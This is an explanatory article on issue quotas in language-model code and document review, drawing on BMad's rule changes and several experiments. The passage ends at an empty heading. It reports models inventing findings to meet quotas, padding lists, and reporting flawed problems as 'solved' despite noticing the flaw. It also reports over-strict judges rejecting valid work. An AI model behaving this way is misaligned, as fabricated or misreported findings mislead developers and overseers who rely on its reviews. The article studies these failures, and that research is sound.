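# Mandatory issue quotas and invented objections from language-model reviewers

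## What an issue quota is

Developers now often ask one language model to review what another has written, such as a code change, a report, a plan, or a draft of a research paper. The model doing the review is the reviewer, and each problem it reports is a finding, whether or not the problem is real. An issue quota is an instruction or rule that requires a minimum number of findings, such as "find at least three issues" at the end of a prompt. The minimum doesn't change with the quality of the work. A good review of a draft with five serious mistakes would exceed a quota of three anyway, but if the draft has no defects, the reviewer can meet the quota only by reporting problems that aren't real. Few experiments have directly tested how often a quota leads reviewers to do this. Most have tested related instructions, such as a request to look again for missed errors.

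### Who acts on a finding

In a team of agents (language models that each have a role and can use tools), a finding matters because someone or something acts on it. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline of three agents. An implementer writes code, a reviewer comments on it, and a fixer changes the code in response.

Other designs bring in a person before anything changes. In *CoWriter*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant in which a lead agent drafts a document with a human author and calls a separate reviewer on demand. The reviewer reads the current document and the agreed writing goal and can look up the sources, but does not see the chat between the lead agent and the human. It returns strengths, issues and suggested fixes, which the lead agent shows to the human.

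Anthropic's *Code Review* is a commercial service that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Several agents search the change in parallel, each for a different class of problem. A verification step then keeps or drops each finding before anyone acts on it, and the service posts the remaining findings with a severity label of "Important", "Nit" or "Pre-existing". The programmer can fix the code by hand or run the local version of the tool with an option that applies the findings directly. The service never blocks a change itself, but it publishes a count of findings at each severity, and a team can write a script that uses the count to refuse any change with at least one Important finding. When the agents find nothing, the service posts a zero-finding report.

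The prompt that passes on a reviewer's finding can be worded to assume that something will change. In a debate set-up from *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), a proposer offers a solution and a critic looks for flaws in it. Under the next prompt, the proposer must address the critique carefully and provide a revised response. The prompt has no separate instruction for cases where the critique is wrong.

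### A correct function and three findings

The following example is an illustration, not the output of an experiment. A programmer writes this Python function:

```python
def mean(xs):
    """Return the mean of a non-empty list."""
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The line in quotation marks is the specification. The body adds up the items and divides by how many there are, so the function meets its specification. A reviewer under a quota of three might nonetheless return:

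- HIGH: crashes on an empty list.
- MEDIUM: no type checks.
- LOW: unclear variable name.

The specification excludes empty lists, so although Python does raise a division error on one, the mistake would be the caller's. The specification also does not require the function to check types. Both findings are fabricated, because the defects they claim do not exist. The reviewer has described the code's behaviour accurately but invented the requirements it supposedly violates. Such findings are hard to dismiss at a glance, because anyone who tries an empty list will see the crash.

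Real reviewers make this kind of mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined cases in which models rejected correct implementations, and found that they confidently justified many of these rejections with unstated constraints or speculative failure scenarios. This is evidence that the example is realistic, but not evidence about the effect of an issue quota, because the study concerned verdicts on whether code meets its requirements.

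The complaint about the variable name is a trivial finding. Some readers would find "values" clearer than "xs", but no competent author would need to act on the complaint, so LOW is the right label. If the reviewer had labeled it HIGH, it would be an inflated finding, which is a real issue whose seriousness the reviewer overstates.

These distinctions depend on the specification. If it did not include the word "non-empty", the crash would be fair to raise and perhaps a real bug. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for model-written peer reviews, has a judging model first decide whether a flaw exists in the paper. The judge answers no for hallucinations, misunderstandings and unreasonable requests. It then rates only the flaws that pass, as either Critical, with a weight of two, or Minor, with a weight of one. Under that scheme, the judge would reject the empty-list finding before considering whether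 HIGH was the right label.

Filler means fabricated or trivial findings that a reviewer reports to reach a required number. Nobody can identify filler from the text of a finding alone, because a reviewer with no quota might have reported the same finding. To attribute a finding to a quota, an experimenter has to give the same work to the same reviewer with and without the quota.

### Precision and recall

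A reviewer's precision is the share of its reported findings that are real, and its recall is the share of the real defects that it reports. Suppose a program has four defects and a reviewer reports five findings. Three describe different defects, and two are fabricated. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. If the reviewer adds five more findings, and only one of them is real and describes the remaining defect, recall rises to 4/4, or 100%, and precision falls to 4/10, or 40%.

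In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on code. They found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but that longer critiques were also more likely to contain hallucinated bugs or nitpicks. They compared critiques of different lengths without requiring a minimum.

A precision figure means little until one knows what the evaluator counted as real. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, had a judging model sort every review comment into one of three groups. A "bug hit" identifies the known bug. A "valid suggestion" is sound and significant but concerns something else. "Noise" is wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. Their precision counts only bug hits, while a second measure, the usefulness rate, counts valid suggestions as well:

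precision = bug hits / all comments

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

GPT-5.2, reviewing 174 pull requests in a single pass, had a precision of 3.56% and a usefulness rate of 83.63%. Much of that gap comes from how Pereira and colleagues built the dataset. Each case contains one bug that developers later found and fixed, and they do not claim to have listed every other problem in the change. If the reviewer finds another real bug, the comment counts as a valid suggestion at best. Precision also depends on what counts in the three findings on the mean function, where it is zero if only defects count and one third if any true remark does.

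Nobody can compute recall without knowing which defects are in the work, so experimenters use planted defects, which are known errors that they insert. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to put subtle bugs into model-written code and to record an explanation of each one. Because a planted defect always gives the reviewer something to find, an experimenter who wants to see what a reviewer does when there is nothing to find needs a clean control, which is work believed to be free of defects. Recall is undefined for a clean control because there are no defects to divide by.

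The word "believed" belongs in that definition because a reviewer may find a real error in a control that was thought to be clean. McAleese and colleagues also ran their critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first human annotator had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, people looked again, and in 24% of cases they judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. A second annotator working without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. An experimenter who scores every finding on a clean control as fabricated will therefore overstate how often the reviewer invents objections. Very small controls, such as the mean function, are safer because a reader can check them completely.

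### Forms of quota

The simplest issue quota is a number in the prompt, such as "report at least three issues". The number can be much higher. Claude Marketplaces' *bmad review adversarial general*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of add-ons for coding agents, describes a review add-on that must report at least ten issues. According to the entry, this "cuts both ways", depending on whether the content needs that much scrutiny.

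Designers also write ranges, such as "3 to 10 issues", in which the lower end is the quota and the upper end is a limit. *PeerCheck* (2026), a project on model-written academic reviews, uses a prompt that calls for 3–6 bullet points of weaknesses. Amar and colleagues ask their reviewer for the 2–4 issues most likely to hurt the experience of the document's intended readers. They also tell it to drop any issue that those readers would not notice or that does not interfere with the document's purpose. When an excellent draft has fewer than two issues left after this filtering, the reviewer has to break one of the two instructions.

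A low range may do no harm on ordinary drafts. Amar and colleagues reproduce one review from their user study, which lists three numbered issues in a blog post about smartphones. One is that the post warned all readers about passive scrolling when the cited source referred only to adolescents, a real error worth fixing. Another is that the post blamed texting where the source had compared all technology-based communication with telephone calls. The review described that wording as only slightly more precise than the evidence warranted. A single review cannot show what happens when a draft has no such errors, and neither can the user study, which compared the whole assistant with a plainer one and did not vary the number of issues.

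The program that runs the reviewer can also impose a quota. It counts the findings and, if there are too few, sends the work back for another pass. The reviewer may never receive a number, only a signal that its last answer was not enough. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, a rule for software projects, halts the process after zero findings until the reviewer re-analyses the work or explains the result. This is in effect a minimum of one finding, with an exception. Without such an exception, the loop ends only when the count is high enough or the program runs out of permitted passes.

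The least visible kind of quota is set by the output format. Software that reads a review usually needs it in fixed fields, and if the "weaknesses" field may not be empty, the minimum is one. In JSON Schema, a common standard for describing such fields, a designer who writes "minItems: 3" sets a quota of three without stating it in a sentence. A text template also sets a quota, but less strictly. The *PeerCheck* prompt, for example, has the model output only the finished review, which has "Weaknesses" as one of its headings. A designer can easily create a quota this way by accident, for instance by copying a conference's review form.

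McAleese and colleagues went below the level of instructions altogether. CriticGPT's critiques consist of quoted passages from the answer, each followed by a comment. In one of their methods the program itself writes the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick a passage and carry on from there. The program produces 28 candidate critiques in this way and chooses the one with the highest value of

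reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

where the reward model is a second model trained to predict how people would rate a critique. The length modifier is a dial for the number of findings, and at the standard setting critiques had four quoted passages on average. This falls short of a quota of four, since a shorter critique can still win if its score is high enough. But every candidate starts by quoting something.

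### Caps and instructions to be critical

A cap sets a maximum number of findings. One of Anthropic's sample instructions is "Report at most five Nits per review", with any others only counted in the summary. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a team's technical lead adjusts the review settings once a month, partly by capping the nits. An empty report satisfies every cap. A reviewer with one sound finding can report it alone under a cap of five, but needs two more to meet a quota of three.

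An instruction to be critical contains no number either. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN, jorgegv (2026), in *Maintainer input and code review*, has an independent agent review every piece of code and tells it "Be very critical". A reviewer that looked hard and found nothing would have followed that instruction. Such wording may still change what a model reports. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* raises the possibility that a prompt's phrasing implies criteria the task does not require, such as best practice or performance. Experiments with stern prompts are therefore relevant to quotas, but only by analogy.

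Some instructions are borderline cases. *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which models debate to produce safer answers, includes a "devil" agent that must always disagree with its targets, whether or not they are correct, and must point out flaws even if these are minor or speculative. The instruction sets no number, but the agent cannot comply by staying silent, so in effect it has a quota of one. However, the agent is there because the debate needs an opponent, whereas a review is supposed to describe the work.

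Some designers instead tell the reviewer in the prompt that it has no quota. The reviewing prompt in *Rubricon* (2026), which looks for gaps in a model's answers, allows an empty list when the answer is already adequate and adds "Do not feel obligated to find issues." *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) tells its review agent, which writes questions about a document, not to target a fixed number of them. Presumably these designers expected reviewers to pad their lists even without a quota. If they were right, a quota adds to an existing tendency, and the number of false findings under a quota will overstate the quota's effect unless it is compared with the number found without one.

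## Why designers require a minimum number of findings

Designers usually set a quota because they fear the reviewer will approve the work without examining it. A reviewer can answer "looks good" after a careful reading that turns up nothing or after a quick skim, and the person who receives that answer can't tell which took place. A quota rules out that answer. The reviewer has to name particular places in the work and claim that something is wrong at each, and a reader can check those claims.

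freeCodeCamp's *How to Apply GAN Architecture to Multi-Agent Code Generation* makes a similar complaint about coding agents: ask one to review its own work and it will report that everything looks great. This is a practitioner's observation, and the remedy it leads to is a second agent. The context (the text a model has in front of it) that produced the code should not also evaluate it. BMad, an open-source framework for developing software with AI agents, combines a separate reviewer with a minimum. BMad Method recommends giving the reviewer a fresh context without the author's reasoning, so that it judges what the author made rather than what the author meant, and also tells it that it must find issues. If such a review finds more than a self-review did, the credit may belong to the fresh context, the minimum or both.

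### When a minimum can help

A quota can improve a review only when the reviewer would otherwise have reported fewer findings than the minimum and a second look could find real defects the reviewer missed. The pressure to add findings is the same when no defects remain, because neither the prompt nor a program that counts findings has information about how many are left.

A second look at approved work sometimes finds real defects. McAleese and colleagues found this with supposedly flawless ChatGPT answers that their critic had flagged, though their experiment used no quota.

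The best argument for tolerating some filler is about cost. In BMad Method's *Review a Change*, the developers put the cost of a bug that escapes into production at a hundred times or more that of one caught during development. They offer this as a rule of thumb. Suppose, for illustration, that catching a real defect saves 100 units of cost and that dismissing a false finding uses up 1 unit. If p is the probability that an extra finding is real, the extra finding is worth having when

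100p > 1 − p

which holds whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. On those figures a reviewer could pad its lists heavily and still be worth running.

The conclusion holds only if a false finding does little harm. If a fixer agent rewrites correct code, or a programmer spends an hour looking for a bug that isn't there, the harm may be closer to 50 units than 1, and at least a third of the extra findings would have to be real for the quota to be worthwhile. Under BMad Method, ten seconds of a person's attention is worth more than ten minutes of computing time, which counts against having people filter the findings. The calculation also assumes that every extra defect was found because of the quota. A second reviewer without a quota might have found the same defects without padding the list.

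People set minimums for one another before language models existed. Some software-inspection norms call for a second inspection when the first finds few defects, and some managers have given testers targets for the number of bugs they report. Inspectors can satisfy the norm by looking again and finding nothing, but testers with a target have to report bugs. Requiring more criticism does not always make people more critical overall. Craig Fox (2006), in *The Availability Heuristic in the Classroom*, asked university students to list either two or ten ways to improve a course and then to rate it. The students who had to list ten rated the course more favourably. Fox's explanation was that students found it hard to think of ten criticisms and took the difficulty as a sign that the course had few faults. He did not measure whether the individual criticisms were sound. A language model that can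 write a tenth criticism as fluently as the first may not respond the same way.

### How lenient models are

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily models approve one another's output. Fourteen models wrote feedback to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs from 69 assignments. Human experts labelled each item of feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid. Invalid items made incorrect suggestions or referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. All 14 models then classified the same items.

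Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items, but they typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. The judges approved most of the bad feedback even though the prompt told them to identify the student's mistakes, compare the code with a corrected version, and write a short analysis before classifying each piece of feedback. This gives designers reason to doubt that requiring a list of issues will force a model to think.

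High accuracy can hide this leniency when most of the work is good. About 7.5% of the labelled items were invalid. If 75 of 1,000 items were invalid, a judge that accepted 96% of the valid items and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would classify 888 valid items and about 19 invalid ones correctly, for an accuracy of about 91%. A judge that accepted every item would score 92.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a much stricter judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid items, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. The table applies both sets of rates to the same 1,000 hypothetical items.

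| | Typical lenient judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid items rejected (of 75) | 19 | 40 |
| Valid items rejected (of 925) | 37 | 150 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 34% | 21% |

The stricter judge catches about twice as many bad items but wrongly rejects about four times as many good ones. The judges are different models and neither had a quota, but a designer who uses a quota to make a lenient reviewer stricter risks a similar rise in wrong rejections. Even the lenient judge is wrong in about two thirds of its rejections, so a model that approves too much can still be unreliable when it objects.

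Combining judges helped only a little. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote, the group caught 19.2% of the invalid items. When they let any four of the 14 judges veto an item, the group caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items.

It is unclear how far this supports quotas, because the judges assessed feedback that someone else had written and were not asked to search the code for problems themselves. The feedback also consisted largely of criticisms of code, so a lenient judge was one that accepted false criticisms. If a designer sets a quota and relies on a second model to remove the filler, that model may therefore leave some of it in.

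Models are also not lenient at every task. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that they rejected correct code. The newest judges that Jain and colleagues tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families, and the rates may differ for later models.

### How BMad's rule changed

BMad's developers adopted quotas, found that at least one minimum was producing invented findings, and then dropped part of the approach. Release notes date some of the changes to within a few days. For the other texts, a dated copy shows only that the wording existed by that date.

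By early January 2026, BMad's code-review workflow required the reviewer to find 3 to 10 specific issues in every review and prohibited lazy approvals. If the reviewer found fewer than three, it received a message in capitals that it was not looking hard enough and an instruction to find at least three more. Taken literally, that instruction set a higher minimum than the original quota, since a reviewer that had found two issues would then need at least five.

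Both passages appear in alexeyv's GitHub complaint, *BMAD code-review workflow needs findings validation step*. alexeyv argued that the rule "incentivizes padding findings with noise to hit the quota" and that no later step checked whether the findings were meaningful. The example came from the review of a unit of work called Story 2.1, in which the workflow reported an incomplete file list and labeled the finding LOW. A reviewer could plausibly use such a finding to fill a quota, because it requires little understanding of the code. But one example cannot show that the quota caused the finding.

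The developers soon reached a similar view about another reviewer, the "edge case hunter", which traces every branch and boundary condition in code and reports only those the code fails to handle. They added it in version 6.0.4, released around 1 March 2026. According to NewReleases' *github bmad-code-org/BMAD-METHOD v6.0.4*, the same release removed a rule that halted this reviewer when it had zero findings. The stated reason was that the rule had been "pressuring the LLM to hallucinate findings when none legitimately exist".

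In this note, the designers themselves report that requiring even one finding led to fabricated findings. The note gives no counts, so it does not show how often this happened or whether it stopped after the change. The rule may also have been easiest to drop for the edge case hunter, because an empty list is a natural result once it has traced every branch. A reviewer asked to find anything wrong has no such stopping point.

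Later in March the project gained a tool for sorting findings. NewReleases' *github bmad-code-org/BMAD-METHOD v6.1.0* credits alexeyv, whose complaint had asked for a validation step, with a "findings-triage" skill that keeps a human in the loop. (A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.)

BMad's general-purpose adversarial reviewer, the add-on that must report at least ten issues, kept its much higher quota. OpenSkillIndex's *BMAD-METHOD bmad-review-adversarial-general*, whose text dates from no later than 1 May 2026, sets the same minimum for a one-line change and a long specification, and instructs the reviewer to assume that problems exist. The skill halts only on zero findings, which it treats as suspicious. A reviewer that returned four findings would break the instruction without triggering the halt, so the ten-issue minimum depended on the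 model following the prompt. In the January workflow, by contrast, a separate branch enforced the count.

Claude Marketplaces recommends the ten-issue skill for stress-testing a draft before it goes out. A high quota probably works best in this setting, because an author who wants a list of possible objections and knows the draft well can quickly discard the bad ones. The same list is more dangerous in an automatic pipeline where a fixer acts on every item.

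### The reasons BMad gives, and its warning

BMad Method's developers justify the rule mainly by pointing to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. In an ordinary review, the reader skims the work, sees nothing alarming and approves it. A reviewer who must find problems has to look longer and is more likely to consider what is missing as well as what is wrong. The developers also expect the rule to produce specific findings rather than vague concerns.

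They illustrate this with two reviews of a login system. The first calls the implementation reasonable and approves it. The second lists five findings, including that the system does not limit failed login attempts and that it stores session tokens where a malicious script could read them. The developers say the second review caught four security vulnerabilities. The example shows why the rule is appealing, but it includes no code, so a reader cannot check whether the five findings are true. A reviewer could write an equally specific list about a system with none of these faults.

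On the same page, the developers warn that an AI told to find problems will find them "even when they don't exist", and tell users to expect nitpicks, misunderstandings of intent and hallucinated concerns. The design therefore requires both a minimum number of findings and a user who decides which ones are real. The developers also suggest running the review again after fixing the findings, but warn that repeated passes eventually produce only nitpicks and false findings.

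A longer version of this documentation, of uncertain authorship, was online at the documentation host Mintlify by April 2026. It adds two reasons for the rule: reviewers defer to senior authors, and they approve work quickly to clear their queue. Both sensibly explain why people approve too easily, but they apply less clearly to a language model, which has no queue to clear and has nobody to defer to if it does not know who wrote the code.

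The Mintlify version also includes examples of false findings. In one, the reviewer reports as HIGH that a function does not check the format of an email address, when another part of the program has already checked it. This is the same kind of mistake as the empty-list finding on the mean function. A reviewer with a fresh context may be especially prone to this mistake because it may not have read the information that would refute the finding.

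The same text lists signs of whether adversarial review is working. Three to eight real issues per review is a good sign, while consistently finding none or one is a sign that the reviewer is not being thorough. Twenty or more suggests nitpicking or hallucination. The text also lists improvement in the quality of later work as a good sign, which conflicts with expecting three to eight issues per review. If authors learn from their reviews, the number of real issues should fall, and a team that improved enough would end up in the range that supposedly indicates poor reviewing.

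### From counting findings to checking them

By mid-2026 the developers had started to judge findings by their evidence. According to release notes from May, reproduced by overctrl, a new investigation skill grades each finding as Confirmed, Deduced or Hypothesized. The report can then include a weak suspicion without presenting it as an established defect.

The main review instructions also changed. Tessl's copy of *bmad-review*, from no later than 1 August 2026, contains a skill that examines work through several "lenses", each with its own method. The general instruction is to "Report what is real — never pad to look thorough." For most lenses an empty result is valid, and the output format allows an empty list and no longer includes severity labels.

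The adversarial lens is an exception because it still treats an empty result as suspicious. A reviewer using it on sound work is told not to pad its findings, but also to doubt the honest answer that there are none. The text no longer sets a general minimum, which should relieve some of the pressure to invent findings, but nobody has published a comparison showing how much remains.

The skill also addresses the original worry about reviewers that don't examine the content. If it cannot read the content and the calling program expects a JSON list of findings, it returns an entry marking the review as skipped, so an empty list cannot mean that the file failed to load. This removes one cause of false approvals without requiring reviewers to find a defect, though it does not prove that a reviewer examined a readable file carefully.

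By the end of August, BMad Method described a process in which several reviewers examine the same change independently and a triage step then checks each finding. The triage step reads the code that the finding names, and enough of the code around it to tell whether the claimed consequence would occur. It dismisses claims that are false or unsupported and records why. The developers still favour exhaustive review and advise teams that care about quality to add more lenses. But they also tell users to stop repeating a review once most of the findings are low-value notes about exotic corner cases, since fixing those complicates the code without improving it. If a third pass still finds serious problems, they recommend looking for a fault in the specification or the project's rules instead of running a fourth.

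In version 6.12.0, released around 4 September 2026, triage began logging a verdict and evidence for every finding. NewReleases' *github bmad-code-org/BMAD-METHOD v6.12.0* also lists a fix for a bug in which some review layers returned nothing. Suspicion of empty results therefore had some basis in BMad's own software, since an empty result could mean that a reviewer had failed. Halting on zero findings could have drawn attention to the bug, but demanding three more issues would not have fixed it.

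## How a quota produces findings when there are none

If a review must contain at least k findings and the work has only D real defects, with D below k, at most D of the findings can be real. Precision therefore cannot exceed D/k, however skilled the reviewer is. Under a quota of three, the best possible precision is 33% for work with one defect and zero for clean work. (Two findings about the same defect count here as one real finding, since otherwise a reviewer could meet the quota by repeating itself.)

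Suppose a team reviews 100 code changes. Sixty are clean, 25 have one defect each and 15 have two, which makes 55 defects. Each review returns exactly three findings, so the team receives 300. Even a reviewer that catches every defect has a precision of only 55/300, or 18%. A reviewer that catches 80% of the defects reports 44 of them, for a precision of 15%. The other 256 findings are filler, including all 180 from the reviews of clean changes.

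A quota does more harm when programmers make fewer mistakes, because the reviewer has to fill it with more false or trivial findings instead of returning a shorter list. The table shows this for a reviewer that catches 80% of defects. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the same reviewer without a quota would report 10 false findings per 100 changes.

| Defects in 100 changes | Real findings | Filler under a quota of three | Precision with the quota | Precision without it |
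|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 44 | 256 | 15% | 81% |
| 20 | 16 | 284 | 5% | 62% |
| 5 | 4 | 296 | 1% | 29% |

Precision falls in the last column too, because any reviewer's false findings make up a larger share of the total when there are few real problems to find. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this effect at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that checks its product's output with language models. Once real failures became rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produced enough false alarms to outnumber them and overwhelm the analysts. In the table, however, the number of false findings stays at 10 without a quota but rises from 256 to 296 with one.

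A quota does little harm when there are more defects than it requires. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with up to nine security vulnerabilities, and with nine in a file they typically found only three or four. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, found 70% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, but only 15% in files that contained nine, or about 1.3 per file. With a quota of three, it would have had to keep looking in files where it had missed most of the vulnerabilities. But the experiment used no quota, so it doesn't show whether the model would have found more vulnerabilities or made some up.

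The arithmetic shows what happens if a reviewer meets its quota on clean work, but not why the reviewer would do so instead of returning a short list and explaining why it is short.

### A request that assumes defects exist

"Find at least three issues" implies that the work has at least three issues, and a reviewer may treat this as information about the work. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested a similar effect by having six models look for grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven known errors. One prompt asked whether the passage had errors, and another stated that it did. Three more gave an exact number of errors, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

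Telling the models that errors existed reliably raised the reported count for only two of the six, by about half an error each. Raising the number in the prompt by four had a much larger effect on the four GPT and Claude models, whose counts rose by 3.3 to 3.7 on average. The counts from the two Gemini models rose by only about 0.1 and 0.2.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o initially reported one real error. When told there were six, it repeated that error and added five unsupported ones, including four complaints about spaces that were not there. It still missed the other three real errors. Giving the models the correct number raised their score for reporting the right number of errors by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

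A stated number could also reduce the count. When asked only whether a passage had errors, GPT-5.4 reported about seven more than the human annotator had marked. When given a number that was two too high, it reported exactly that number. An issue quota would not restrain a model in this way because it sets only a minimum. Yang's prompts also stated how many errors a passage had instead of demanding a number of findings, and every passage contained errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models follow numbers, but it does not test how they respond to a quota when the work has no errors.

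Models also often fail to challenge false premises in other kinds of question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall and 37–70% at the strongest level. The researchers also read 240 responses that supported false claims and found fabricated evidence in about 12% of them, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing in support of the claim. A quota likewise asks the model to support a conclusion already assumed in the prompt. These tests date from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

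Assumptions built into a prompt can hide defects as well as produce them. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), two models judged whether code had certain signs of poor design, and changing only the prompt's wording reversed 40–72% of their judgements. When the prompt said that the code had already passed an automatic check, both models tended to agree. Misleading prompts of this kind cut recall to zero for some of the signs.

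### Two instructions that conflict

A reviewer cannot accurately report three issues in work that has none. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, includes a simple version of this conflict. Some of its prompts ask for more items than exist, such as too many days of the week that contain a given letter, and a correct response has to point out the mistake in the prompt.

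The experiment closest to a quota tested extraction, in which a model copies particular items out of a document. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, each with a known number of items. They asked eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for every item of a given kind. In one condition the prompt included a JSON schema with a "minItems" value of three or five, though no program enforced it.

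When the documents contained fewer items than the minimum, 55.4% of the lists were too long, compared with 34.5% when there was no minimum. For example, given an email with one request and a minimum of three, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence explaining it, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Most of the padding was likewise real text from the document, but not the kind of item requested. In a code review, the closest equivalent is an accurate remark that does not describe a defect.

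Two controls tie the effect to the minimum. The minimum added nothing when the document already held enough items, and a maximum in its place barely changed how often lists ran too long. Raising the minimum from three to five added about 0.6 entries to the average list. The experiment tested a minimum count directly, but the models were copying items rather than judging work, so it still needs to be repeated with reviewers and clean controls.

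Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested a more extreme case in which no true answer could fill the form. Usman gave models a social-media post with the number of replies but none of their text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in ordinary prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to complete a JSON form with a required sentiment field. An instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three of the other five models that were given it. If reviewers behave similarly, telling them not to pad may do little while the output format still requires three findings.

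But the type of field mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. It chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials, but invented complaints to fill a list with a minimum length in only 3. It never invented a quotation, and wrote in that field that none was available. A reviewer could also use a text field to explain that it had found nothing, but it couldn't do so in a severity field that accepts only low, medium or high.

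Models also differ in how they respond to an impossible form. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete the social-media form in all 40 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated an answer in 90%. But the prompt can matter more than the model. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding prompts, some about software packages that do not exist. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in results, and differences between models explained 15%.

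### Recognising the problem and answering anyway

A reviewer might report filler because it believes the findings, or it might recognise that the work is sound and fill the list anyway. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) shows that something like the second can happen. Yang and Wang tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Two independent methods verified the answers and the flaws. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but every reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

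Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave 90 replies to the flawed problems, and 12 did not reject the problem. All 12 stated the flaw. Eleven of them answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved, while the twelfth gave numbers that did not fit any possible version.

One problem involved a beam resting on a bed that could push it up but not pull it down. According to the mechanics, the left end should have risen by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version of the problem included a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, then calculated the answer without it and marked the problem as solved. A program that read only the status would miss this objection, which an engineer would see in the full reply.

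This is only an analogy for issue quotas, because the models were solving problems rather than reviewing work, and nobody gave them a minimum number of findings. They were also allowed to reject the problem, an option that a strict quota removes, and they did so or withheld an answer in 78 of the 90 replies. Still, a model can identify what is wrong with a request and return the kind of answer requested anyway. If reviewers do the same under a quota, making them better at judging code will not be enough to prevent filler.

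The failure rate is also less stable than 12 in 90 suggests. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Eight of the 12 failures in the first three runs came from the beam problems, where ignoring one bad reading is a natural repair. Other language models judged whether each reply had stated the flaw, and no human expert checked their labels. Some older models failed differently. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rejected only 3 of the 30 problems, and in 14 cases it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion.

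### Rerunning until the count is high enough

A program that reruns a review until the count is high enough will accept false findings as readily as true ones. Even a careful reviewer of clean work will probably produce a false one if the program asks often enough. Suppose the program requires one finding, and each pass over clean work has an independent probability f of producing one. After n passes, the probability that the program has accepted a false finding is

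1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 10%, this comes to 41% after five passes and 65% after ten. The loop has this effect even if the reviewer is not told about the quota, because it discards correct answers and keeps the first wrong one.

In practice, asking for another pass probably increases f. Barali and Paudel tested a common version of this loop, in which a program rejects a list that is too short and gives the model the error message. The share of padded lists rose in every run, and for Qwen3.5-9B it rose from 10% to 69%. Three further independent attempts at 10% each would have raised the total to only 34%, so the message itself probably encouraged padding. This experiment tests the rerun rule directly, though again on extraction.

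### What training may reward

Developers may also have trained models in ways that make an empty review unlikely. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise answers, mostly summaries. They taught the models to judge whether an answer had any flaw and, as a separate task, to write a critique. The critique examples came from answers already labelled as flawed. For their artificial tasks, for instance, they used 100,000 judging examples, half with incorrect answers, and took all 50,000 critique examples from the incorrect half.

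A model trained this way sees no examples of critiques that find nothing wrong. The researchers acknowledged that they "force" it to criticise even a perfect answer. Their design allowed for this, because the model also estimated whether an answer was flawed, and that estimate could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique. A developer who kept the critique task but dropped the estimate would in effect give the reviewer a quota of one issue per answer.

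Human ratings could add to the problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, although CriticGPT sometimes hallucinated bugs. If raters do not check every claim, training on their preferences could reward critiques that look thorough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more generally that the objectives used in training would lead models to produce errors even if the training data contained none.

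The evidence that training causes filler is indirect. Usman argues that training explains why Haiku refused the impossible form while the larger Sonnet completed it, since size did not predict the result. But the models may differ in many other ways. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training two otherwise identical reviewers, only one of them on examples of sound work paired with an empty review, and then giving both the same clean controls.

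### Whether missing context explains it

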